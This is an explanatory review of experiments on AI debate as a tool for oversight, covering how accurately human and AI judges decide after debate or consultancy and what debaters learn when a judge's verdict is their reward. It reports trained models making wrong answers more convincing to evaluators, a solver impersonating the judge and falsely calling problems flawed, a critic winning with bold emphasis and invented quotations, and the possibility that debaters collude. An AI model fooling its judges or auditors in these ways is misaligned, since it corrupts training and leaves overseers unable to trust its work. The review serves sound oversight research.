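After the debates, 53 of the 92 judges (57.6%) were right, up from less than 50% before. Guessing would give 50% on average, but if all the judges had tossed coins, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time, so this result doesn't establish that they ended up better than chance.

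The judges' accuracy started low mainly because of how Carro and colleagues designed the experiment. About half the judges held a false belief about the general topic, and the researchers wrote each false statement to fit that belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will doubt that the United States banned passenger flights on one. Only nine of the 45 judges with a false belief chose the true statement before the debate.

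A group that starts below 50% accuracy can improve by changing its answers at random, because it has more wrong answers to abandon than right ones. Random switching would explain only about four of the 16 points gained here. In the debates, 19 of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer (35%) switched to the right one, while four of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) switched to the wrong one. In the consultancies, judges abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (18 of 41 and 16 of 39). These counts are better evidence than the final score that debate helped, because they show that judges in the debates abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones.

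Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers both among judges with a false general belief (13 of 36) and among those with a true one (six of 18). Accuracy rose by 24 points in the first group and nine in the second, but judges with a false belief started with twice as many wrong answers, so general beliefs mattered less than this difference suggests. Like Rahman and colleagues' results, this suggests that debate can help people with opposing views about equally, though the numbers are small. Even after the debate, only 44% of judges with a false general belief were right.

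### Did debate beat consultancy?

A significant gain after debate and no gain after consultancy do not prove that debate worked better, because the difference between the two could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues report a direct comparison of the two for only one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and they found no significant difference in final accuracy.

In a rough comparison based on the published counts, people's final accuracy was 8.9 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 24, so consultancy might have been as good or better. Accuracy improved by about 19 points more with debate, with an interval from about 2 to 36, but this comparison favours debate because its judges started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

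Judges in the consultancy group were also more likely to hold a true general belief (60%, compared with 51% in the debate group), which should have helped them judge accurately. The researchers paid an average of £11.48 an hour for consultancies and £16.93 for debates, and the better pay may have encouraged debate judges to read more carefully. The experiment suggests that people judge more accurately after debates than after consultancies, but it can't confirm this.

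In another group, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered about the debated statement. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, which is possible, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance either.

### Why knowledgeable judges can lose

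AI judges in the same experiment already knew most of the answers at the start. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Accuracy didn't change significantly for GPT-4o or two Gemini models.

Three small open models were all less accurate after the debates, but only Gemma-3-4B's decline, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. The order of the arguments strongly affected these models. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second.

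The results for the larger models have another possible explanation. If a share *a* of judges start out right, a debate corrects a share *c* of those who are wrong and misleads a share *d* of those who are right, the final accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*

In the human debates, 35.2% of initially wrong answers became right (*c* = 0.352), and 10.5% of initially right answers became wrong (*d* = 0.105). These rates raise accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. But a group that started at 85% and switched at the same rates would fall to about 81%. At these rates, debate helps only groups that start below 77%, because above that level more right answers are lost than wrong ones are corrected.

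Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned about one in ten of its right answers, as people did, but corrected only 18% of its wrong ones, compared with 35% for people. It was therefore somewhat worse at learning from debates, though much of the difference between its overall result and people's comes from how accurate each was beforehand. GPT-5.2 started with high accuracy and still improved, correcting 13 of its 30 wrong answers and abandoning only two of its 168 right ones. People who know a subject well would probably also abandon fewer right answers than people who are guessing.

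To give the AI judges more to correct, Carro and colleagues also instructed some of them to hold a false general belief. After debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers had told these judges to answer from the assigned belief but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may therefore reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions more than how open it was to evidence.

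### An adviser who is wrong half the time

All the consultancies with human judges followed Michael and colleagues' design, in which the adviser defends the wrong answer about half the time. This proportion matters because judges' accuracy depends heavily on whether the adviser is right. In the counts published by Rahman and colleagues, judges were right 70% of the time after debates, which was 14 points lower than when a single adviser was right (84%) and 33 points higher than when the adviser was wrong (37%).

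If the adviser is right a share *h* of the time, and judges respond to it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy under consultancy should be about 37% + 47% × *h*. An adviser who is right about 70% of the time would match the 70% accuracy from debate, and one who is right 90% of the time would raise judges' accuracy to about 79%. In practice, judges would probably trust the 90% adviser more, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

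Debate could still be the better choice for oversight, because the purpose of oversight is to catch errors. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets ten wrong. At the rates above, judges in consultancies would catch about four of the ten errors and reject about 14 of the 90 right answers. If judges of debates are right 70% of the time, whether the system's answer is right or wrong, they would catch seven errors and reject 27 right answers. The better choice therefore depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a rejected right answer.

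### Does truth win, or does the judge just see more?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The Elo ratings fit this idea, since models were more persuasive when they defended right answers, and this advantage was larger for more skilled models. But debate may instead help mainly by giving judges access to text they can't read themselves. A few well-chosen quotations might settle a question about a story even if right answers were no easier to defend.

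In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people judged correctly 60% of the time alone, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with two debaters. Access to a single adviser therefore accounted for 18 of the 28 percentage points people gained with debate. For AI judges, it accounted for only six of 28 points.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right more often with debate than with consultancy, even though they saw less of the story. Pairs of debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of it, while human advisers revealed 5.8%. The amount of hidden text therefore can't explain why debate did better. Debate seems to have helped because of which passages judges saw, and because an opponent had a reason to show them what a dishonest debater had left out.

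However, an opponent who finds a missing passage helps most when the judge can't look for it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage in reading tasks shrinks when the judge can see the text. Its own experiments didn't hide any information from the judge. In the debates, one AI model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancies had no critic.

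The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising incorrect ones. This prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all 100 is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. No text was hidden from the judges, so revealing hidden text can't be the only way debate helps. On a programming problem, for example, the critic could offer an input that would make the program fail, and the judge could work through it. Judges became less likely to approve incorrect solutions, and they didn't reject many more correct ones.

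The gains appeared only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and judges did less checking of their own once a critic took part.

These results are weaker support for the idea that the side telling the truth wins arguments. In the three successful pairings, judges came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, and dropping the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. One independent opinion from a better checker, which the judge then verified, was enough to produce the improvement. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so the experiment didn't test whether an honest critic can beat a skilled liar.

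For people, the evidence is less clear. Carro and colleagues' debaters knew facts that the judges didn't know and couldn't look up, although the experiment hid no document from the judges. In the supersonic debate, the truthful side mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, which may help a judge just as a quotation from a hidden story does. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources, so their experiment has a similar limitation.

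The false side may also have been unusually weak, which could explain part of the true side's apparent advantage. Carro and colleagues required it to argue consistently with the false general belief, so in the same debate it had to deny that anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. It might have been more convincing if it could have chosen its arguments freely. Developers also train AI models to be honest, which may make them worse at defending false answers. Khan's team found that on many other datasets, models assigned a wrong answer often conceded or admitted their errors.

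A better test would give judges all the relevant evidence, use debaters whose only advantage is better reasoning, and make the dishonest debater as skilled as the honest one. Without such a test, the human results support only the conclusion that debate helps people who lack relevant information, especially when a single adviser might mislead them. It is unclear how much debate helps people who have the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

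### Results side by side

In all four experiments with human judges, accuracy was about nine or ten points higher after debate than after consultancy, except when GPT-4 replaced Michael and colleagues' human debaters. The similarity of these margins is partly a coincidence, since the tasks, judges and debaters differed and Carro and colleagues' margin is very uncertain. Where accuracy before the exchange differed between the two groups, the table gives both figures.

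| Experiment | Debaters | What the judge lacked | Judges | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The story | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | The story | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | The story | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
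| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | The debaters' reference sources | People | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Specialist knowledge | People | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Little, since it knew most answers | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% (consultancy), 85% (debate) | 77% | 79% |

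## What do AI debaters learn when a judge's verdict is their reward?

When a judge's verdict is the reward, training makes debaters more likely to repeat whatever won. A mistaken verdict therefore affects later debates as well as the answer to the current one. Over many rounds, a judge's slight preference for the wrong thing can end up shaping most of what a model writes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes careful answers 90% of the time and showy ones 10% of the time. Careful answers are right 80% of the time and showy ones 60%. The judge accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but is nine points more likely to accept any answer in a showy style. Liu and colleagues measured a shift of about that size in people. Overall, the judge accepts 64% of careful answers and 67% of showy ones. If each round of training makes a style more or less common in proportion to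 how often it wins, the odds of a showy answer after *n* rounds are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.67 / 0.64)ⁿ

After about 48 rounds, half the answers are showy, and after 100 rounds, 92% are. By then, accuracy has fallen from 78% to 62%. The judge's acceptance rate has risen from 64.3% to 66.7%, so anyone watching only that rate would think the model had improved slightly.

The showy style spreads because it gains nine points of approval and loses only six through its lower accuracy. If the judge accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the same drop in accuracy would lower approval by 14 points, and training would eliminate the showy style. A judge can therefore be biased and still train a model well, if it is good enough at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate training relies on an opponent to help the judge tell them apart.

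### Training on approval alone

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked at what happens without an opponent. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used automatic substitutes for human approval. For the questions, they used models trained on people's past ratings. For the programs, they checked whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because people checking code had mostly written simple tests.

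Forty-five people then evaluated answers from before and after training. They had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program. They accepted the trained models' work 6 to 14 points more often, although it was barely more correct. They also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
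|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence they invented after training was more convincing, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program for the same problem. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so carelessness doesn't explain why they made more mistakes.

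In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. The human evaluations still show that a model can learn to make wrong answers more convincing to people when its reward is badly flawed, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

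### Training against a copy of itself

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, gave the model an opponent. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, partly because the original sided with a lone adviser 72% of the time. The debaters learned as follows:

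1. The model debates a copy of itself and writes two alternative speeches at each of its turns.
2. Each alternative continues to the end of the debate, where the judge says how confident it is in the model's side.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write the speech that led to higher confidence.

None of these steps uses the correct answer, but the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the model they started from. The researchers also trained consultants, who argued without an opponent. The consultants became more convincing too, but training them did not make the judge more accurate.

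By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the debaters and consultants with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across versions of the debater and 0.51 across versions of the consultant, so the consultants may have learned to exploit quirks of the training judge.

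The judge seems to have benefited mostly from comparing the evidence for both answers, and rebuttals don't seem to explain the debaters' advantage. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 77% after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge was also as accurate after one round of debate as after two.

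### The DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate training makes a model better at solving problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which was much stronger than the one Arnesen's team had used. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those in a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The judge could solve about two thirds of them itself. The model in training started slightly below the judge's level but soon overtook it.

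The researchers compared three ways of rewarding the solver. In the first, its reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour. In the second, a critic played by the same model attacked the solution before the vote and earned the remaining share. In the third, the reward depended on whether the solver's final answer matched the correct one, which gave an approximate ceiling for the other two. In the first two, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

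| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. Accuracy took longer to rise when a critic was added, but it reached a higher peak and stayed near it. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points).

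The 45% is less certain than it sounds, because the ceiling comes from a single training run and the statistics treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key would probably train for too long. The reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, so the developer can't see when to stop.

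To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and around 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here *TP* and *FP* count the right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* count the wrong and right ones that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 65 of these and ten of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If the solver learns to fool the judge, which then accepts 69 of the right solutions and 25 of the wrong ones, the solver's reward rises from 75% to 94% but the judge's MCC falls to 0.29. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when it worked alone and held up for much longer with a critic.

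Without a critic, the solver fooled the judge by impersonating the judge or an opponent in its solutions, using authoritative language, and claiming that problems were flawed. About 90% of its solutions included impersonation by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't start impersonating anyone, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

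Such tricks may spread quickly because the same trick can work on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them did. This explanation is tentative, and the researchers don't fully understand why training with a critic worked better.

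### What the critic learned

The critic's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and to object only to errors that mattered. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, so although it often conceded early in training, it rarely did by the end. It ended up behaving the same way as a critic instructed to attack.

Some of the critic's objections were good, such as pointing out steps that the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critic also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Their main result held only when they kept the critic's visible output short. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. They now expect debate training to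 produce judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players.

Reward can also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong final answers, training restored its accuracy to about the usual peak, probably because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. This is a mild test because a model may give up an instruction more easily than a goal it learned in earlier training.

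The critic's theatrics don't seem to come from an inability to find errors. When the researchers trained a critic on correct answers in a separate experiment, it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdicts too rarely. In either case, a critic that can identify errors may still win more verdicts with emphasis than with explanation.

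Letting the solver reply to the critic helped the weakened judge, which the critic had swayed with invented quotations. Accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. But in its replies, the solver also resorted to writing in capital letters and accusing the critic of misconduct.

Other attempts have had worse results. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained agents in a related game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. The agents either exploited weaknesses in the model that evaluated them or stopped giving it useful information. Debate training has worked under some rules and failed under others, and it is too early to say which is typical.

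Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies, because they discard it after training and keep only the solver. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who makes the best case available whether or not the client is guilty. This works if false objections push the solver to write clearer, better-supported solutions, but fails if the judge believes those objections so often that the solver is no longer rewarded for being right.

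### When a critic makes the reward more accurate

Developers can check whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts before training on those verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) ran this check on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. In each pairing, one strong model played both solver and critic, and the weaker judge came from the same developer. The researchers also reviewed samples of the judges' written reasoning to see how often the judges had worked through a problem themselves. The table gives these rates for cases where the judge's verdict was correct.

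| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
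| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions. The critic helped only when it spotted wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. The two pairings that didn't meet the first condition didn't meet the second either, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more than the other.

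In the successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The researchers consider this especially valuable for training. Accepting a wrong answer rewards a model for bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But in the DeepMind game, rejecting a right solution also rewards the critic for a bad objection, so both kinds of error reinforce bad arguments.

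A follow-up by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems. The critic now made judges significantly more accurate in five of eight combinations of task and models, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. The researchers also found signs that judges were mostly copying the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics probably made more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the gap. Still, a judge that follows the critic so closely could be easy to exploit once the critic is rewarded for objecting.

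Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested that kind of pressure without training anything. For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions, drew several at random and kept the one the judge liked best. Drawing more solutions selects more strongly for the judge's approval. If one of the 50 solutions is wrong but is the judge's favourite, the researchers would keep it 2% of the time with one draw, 18% with ten draws and 33% with 20, drawing with replacement.

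Selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on programming problems, but adding a critic prevented this. Selecting for approval raised accuracy on visual puzzles by about 20 points, even without a critic. Choosing the critic's most damaging objections made no clear difference on any task compared with using an ordinary critic.

The DeepMind team found the opposite in early experiments, where a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. One possible reason is that selection can only choose among solutions a model already writes, while training can produce new ones, so a solver that trains long enough may learn what a fixed critic overlooks.

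### Why AI judges stand in for people

All these training experiments used AI models or simple tests to supply the reward, because people are too slow. Kenton and colleagues point out that an AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens, which are short pieces of text. A person reading 240 words per minute would need about 52 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, and training requires verdicts on a great many attempts. The team expects developers to use their current models to judge the next generation.

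An AI judge can replace people only if its preferences match theirs. *Debatable Intelligence* compared 23 AI models with the human raters of 631 opening speeches from the Project Debater research. Some models agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. Larger models also tended to rank the speeches more as people did, though OpenAI's o3 did relatively poorly.

The scores themselves matched less well. Strong AI judges were harsher than people, especially towards machine-written speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave human experts' speeches an average of about 4 out of 5, as people did, but it gave speeches by the early language model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the average people gave them. Harshness alone might do little harm in training, which usually compares an answer's score with the scores of other answers. Exaggerated differences between scores matter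 more, because they strengthen the reward for whatever the judge likes.

Five AI judges preferred GPT-4.1's speeches to those of human experts. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so it is unclear whether a human audience would agree. The researchers suggest that the speeches' tidy structure may have helped.

Agreement on these speeches is only limited reassurance about training. The ratings measured quality, not whether claims were true, and an opening speech doesn't answer an opponent. The people and systems that produced the speeches also hadn't trained to please these judges, so the speeches may not expose a weakness in the judges that a debater would find only after thousands of attempts.

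### Rules, audits and human judgement

If AI models give the verdicts, people need another way to influence training. Kenton and colleagues think people should write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong. People would then make a few careful decisions instead of a huge number of hurried ones. The DeepMind team did this when it restricted the critic's output after noticing that the critic was winning too often.

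But the team had an answer key, which showed that accuracy was falling sharply. Auditors of open-ended research or long reports would have to recognise bad work without one, even though the model had been trained to make its work convincing. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples can be misled like anyone else.

Their figures show how an audit could miss errors. Suppose auditors check 100 answers, ten of which are wrong, and accept wrong answers as often as the evaluators in the first row of the table above did. They would catch about six of the ten before the model was trained, but only three or four afterward. The auditors would report about 40% fewer errors even though the model made as many as before. Experts with more than three minutes per answer should do better, but the plan works only if they improve enough to keep up with the model.

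Kenton's team suggests using a more powerful AI judge that isn't used in training to check results when there is no answer key. People would then have to decide whether to trust that judge, perhaps by testing it on questions they can answer and assuming it does as well on the rest.

Auditors would also need to know that the debaters are really competing, because debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Kenton and colleagues note that systems that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, and hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and using training to keep them competing. An auditor would have to distinguish a critic that deliberately raises weak objections from one that has found no better ones, and the two may look much alike.

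## What makes a judge harder to mislead?

Some of a judge's weaknesses depend on the debate's format, so researchers can reduce them by changing the rules. The simplest change is an equal length limit. Longer speeches may have won votes in the detective debates, and the critic in the DeepMind experiment won almost every debate until the researchers kept its output short. A limit stops a debater from winning just by saying more, but the debater can still fill 100 words with the most misleading argument it can find.

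Short speeches can also make a judge easier to mislead. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in 2019 on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. With only 250 characters for an argument, debaters couldn't define their terms precisely, and dishonest debaters exploited the ambiguity. The judge couldn't simply penalise vague statements, because at that length honest debaters made them too.

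Barnes and colleagues had debaters write each round at the same time, so that neither side gained an advantage from speaking first or last. They also had each side present its own case and attack the other's, because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked a misleading account of the problem. With simultaneous turns, however, every reply comes a round late, and nobody answers either side's final speech. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that simultaneous turns made little difference to AI judges' accuracy, so fairness is a stronger reason to use them than accuracy.

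Showing each debate in both orders prevents the order from favouring true answers or false ones overall, but it doesn't correct any single verdict. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was about 41 points more accurate when the argument for the true statement came first, so its verdict must have changed with the order in at least about 41% of the debates. A developer could discard the verdicts that change, but this means judging every debate twice. With human judges, it also takes a second person, because someone who has already read a debate can't judge it as if for the first time.

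### Instructions for the judge

Barnes and colleagues also gave their judges instructions, which worked somewhat like a checklist:

- Assume that at least one debater is completely honest.
- Accept any claim that both debaters agree on.
- Decide against a debater if there is compelling evidence that they lied or misled.
- Concentrate on the final round, and read earlier rounds only for context.

The aim was to have the judge look for evidence of a lie, which is easier than weighing two whole cases against each other. This assumes that one debater is honest, but both may lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy if the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time. But having two dishonest debaters could matter in training, because a judge who reliably rewards only complete honesty gives a dishonest debater no reason to become slightly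 less dishonest.

They were less sure about another instruction, which told judges to treat an objection as probably valid if the other side had conceded it. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning and faces an objection they could defeat 80% of the time. Contesting it would make the whole debate depend on that dispute, so conceding may be safer, even though the objection is wrong.

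Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Their earlier, less structured debates had been unreliable even when capable judges spent about an hour. They don't report comparing judges with and without the instructions for judges, so it is unclear how much the instructions helped. Instructions can matter at least for AI judges, since *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that the benefit of a critic roughly halved for one pair of models when the judge got simpler instructions.

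A scoring sheet might help a judge consider each part of an argument, but it could also lead the judge to give presentation more weight. Belluzzo and colleagues' raters gave an AI debater high marks for clarity and confidence, and its average score looked better than its win rate. De Wynter and Yuan's annotators didn't always choose the side whose arguments had the higher total score. Neither study shows whether totals or overall impressions are more accurate, because the debates had no answer key.

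Telling judges to score only the evidence may not be enough to keep them from being misled. In the detective debates, judges who relied on physical evidence still chose the side with the rhetorical device 69% of the time.

### Three judges instead of one

If three judges make independent decisions and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

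Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces the effect of one judge's mistake, but it makes shared mistakes worse. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by taking people who had judged the same debate separately and putting them into 72 groups of three. In one version, every vote counted equally. In another, votes counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one judge who was 95% confident could outvote two who were 40% and 45% confident.

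The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it when votes counted equally, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Both improvements were statistically significant, but they mostly reflect the effect of the debate, because the same groups were compared before and after it.

Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, single judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. The formula predicts about 63% for groups of three such judges, which is close to the result when votes counted equally. Weighting votes by confidence added almost three more points, but that means only two more groups out of 72 were right. The comparison between groups and single judges is also rough because not every judge was in a group.

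Voting helped little when most of a group shared a false belief. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members had begun with a true general belief about the topic, but only 44% of the time, up from 19%, when most had begun with a false one. Each verdict also required three people to read the debate instead of one.

### Letting the judges talk

Judges might correct one another's mistakes if they could discuss the debate before deciding. Carro and colleagues put 127 people into chat rooms of two to four judges. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and ended the discussion after three to ten minutes. Another 105 people each talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers.

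The researchers also ran panels of three or seven AI judges. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic background. They told each judge to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, and one belief always outnumbered the other by one judge. This design partly explains why accuracy was near 50%.

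| Judges | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| People talking with each other | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People talking with two AI models | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of one model | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of one model | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three judges from mixed models | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

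Of these changes, only the fall when three copies had to agree and the rise in the mixed panels of seven were statistically significant. Part of the fall occurred because 4.1% of the panels that had to agree never did, and the researchers counted them as wrong. Accuracy in the mixed panels of seven had dropped by three points during the debate, so they finished only three points above where they began.

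Discussion made people in the human groups more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100, while the number who were right went from 80 to 79. A developer who saw only the confidence ratings might think the discussion had helped.

The AI judges tended to conform to the majority. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

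In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges under pressure to conform were more likely to abandon the right answer than to adopt it. Those with a true general belief abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted it 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in mixed panels of seven, where 11.1% abandoned the right answer and 27.8% adopted it. Different models may make different mistakes, which would let the judges correct one another. But the judges in the mixed panels also had varied demographic backgrounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the backgrounds.

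Panels of seven judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three after the debate or the discussion, though they cost more than twice as much to run.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Another remedy is to let judges abstain when they are unsure. Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of about 220 human verdicts were right. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts, or about 60.

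The discarded verdicts must therefore have been right about 56% of the time, so they contained little information. But someone still has to decide those cases, and they may be the hard questions where people most need oversight.

Discarding a judge's low-confidence verdicts doesn't always improve accuracy. In the detective debates, judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. AI judges instructed to hold a false belief were usually wrong, and they were more confident when wrong than when right. Discarding their low-confidence verdicts would therefore tend to remove a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones. A developer would need to use questions with known answers to check how confidence relates to accuracy for each kind of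 judge and debate.

### Pinning down an evasive debater

Better judges can't help much if a dishonest debater never says anything definite. In the early OpenAI debates, dishonest debaters often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. One debater responded to an opponent's question about ice of varying density by asking what that meant and then posing a new question.

Barnes and colleagues responded with a stricter format:

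1. Each debater supports their position with two to four short claims.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or contests the objections they face.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. After the last round, the judge decides who won that round, and this settles the whole debate.

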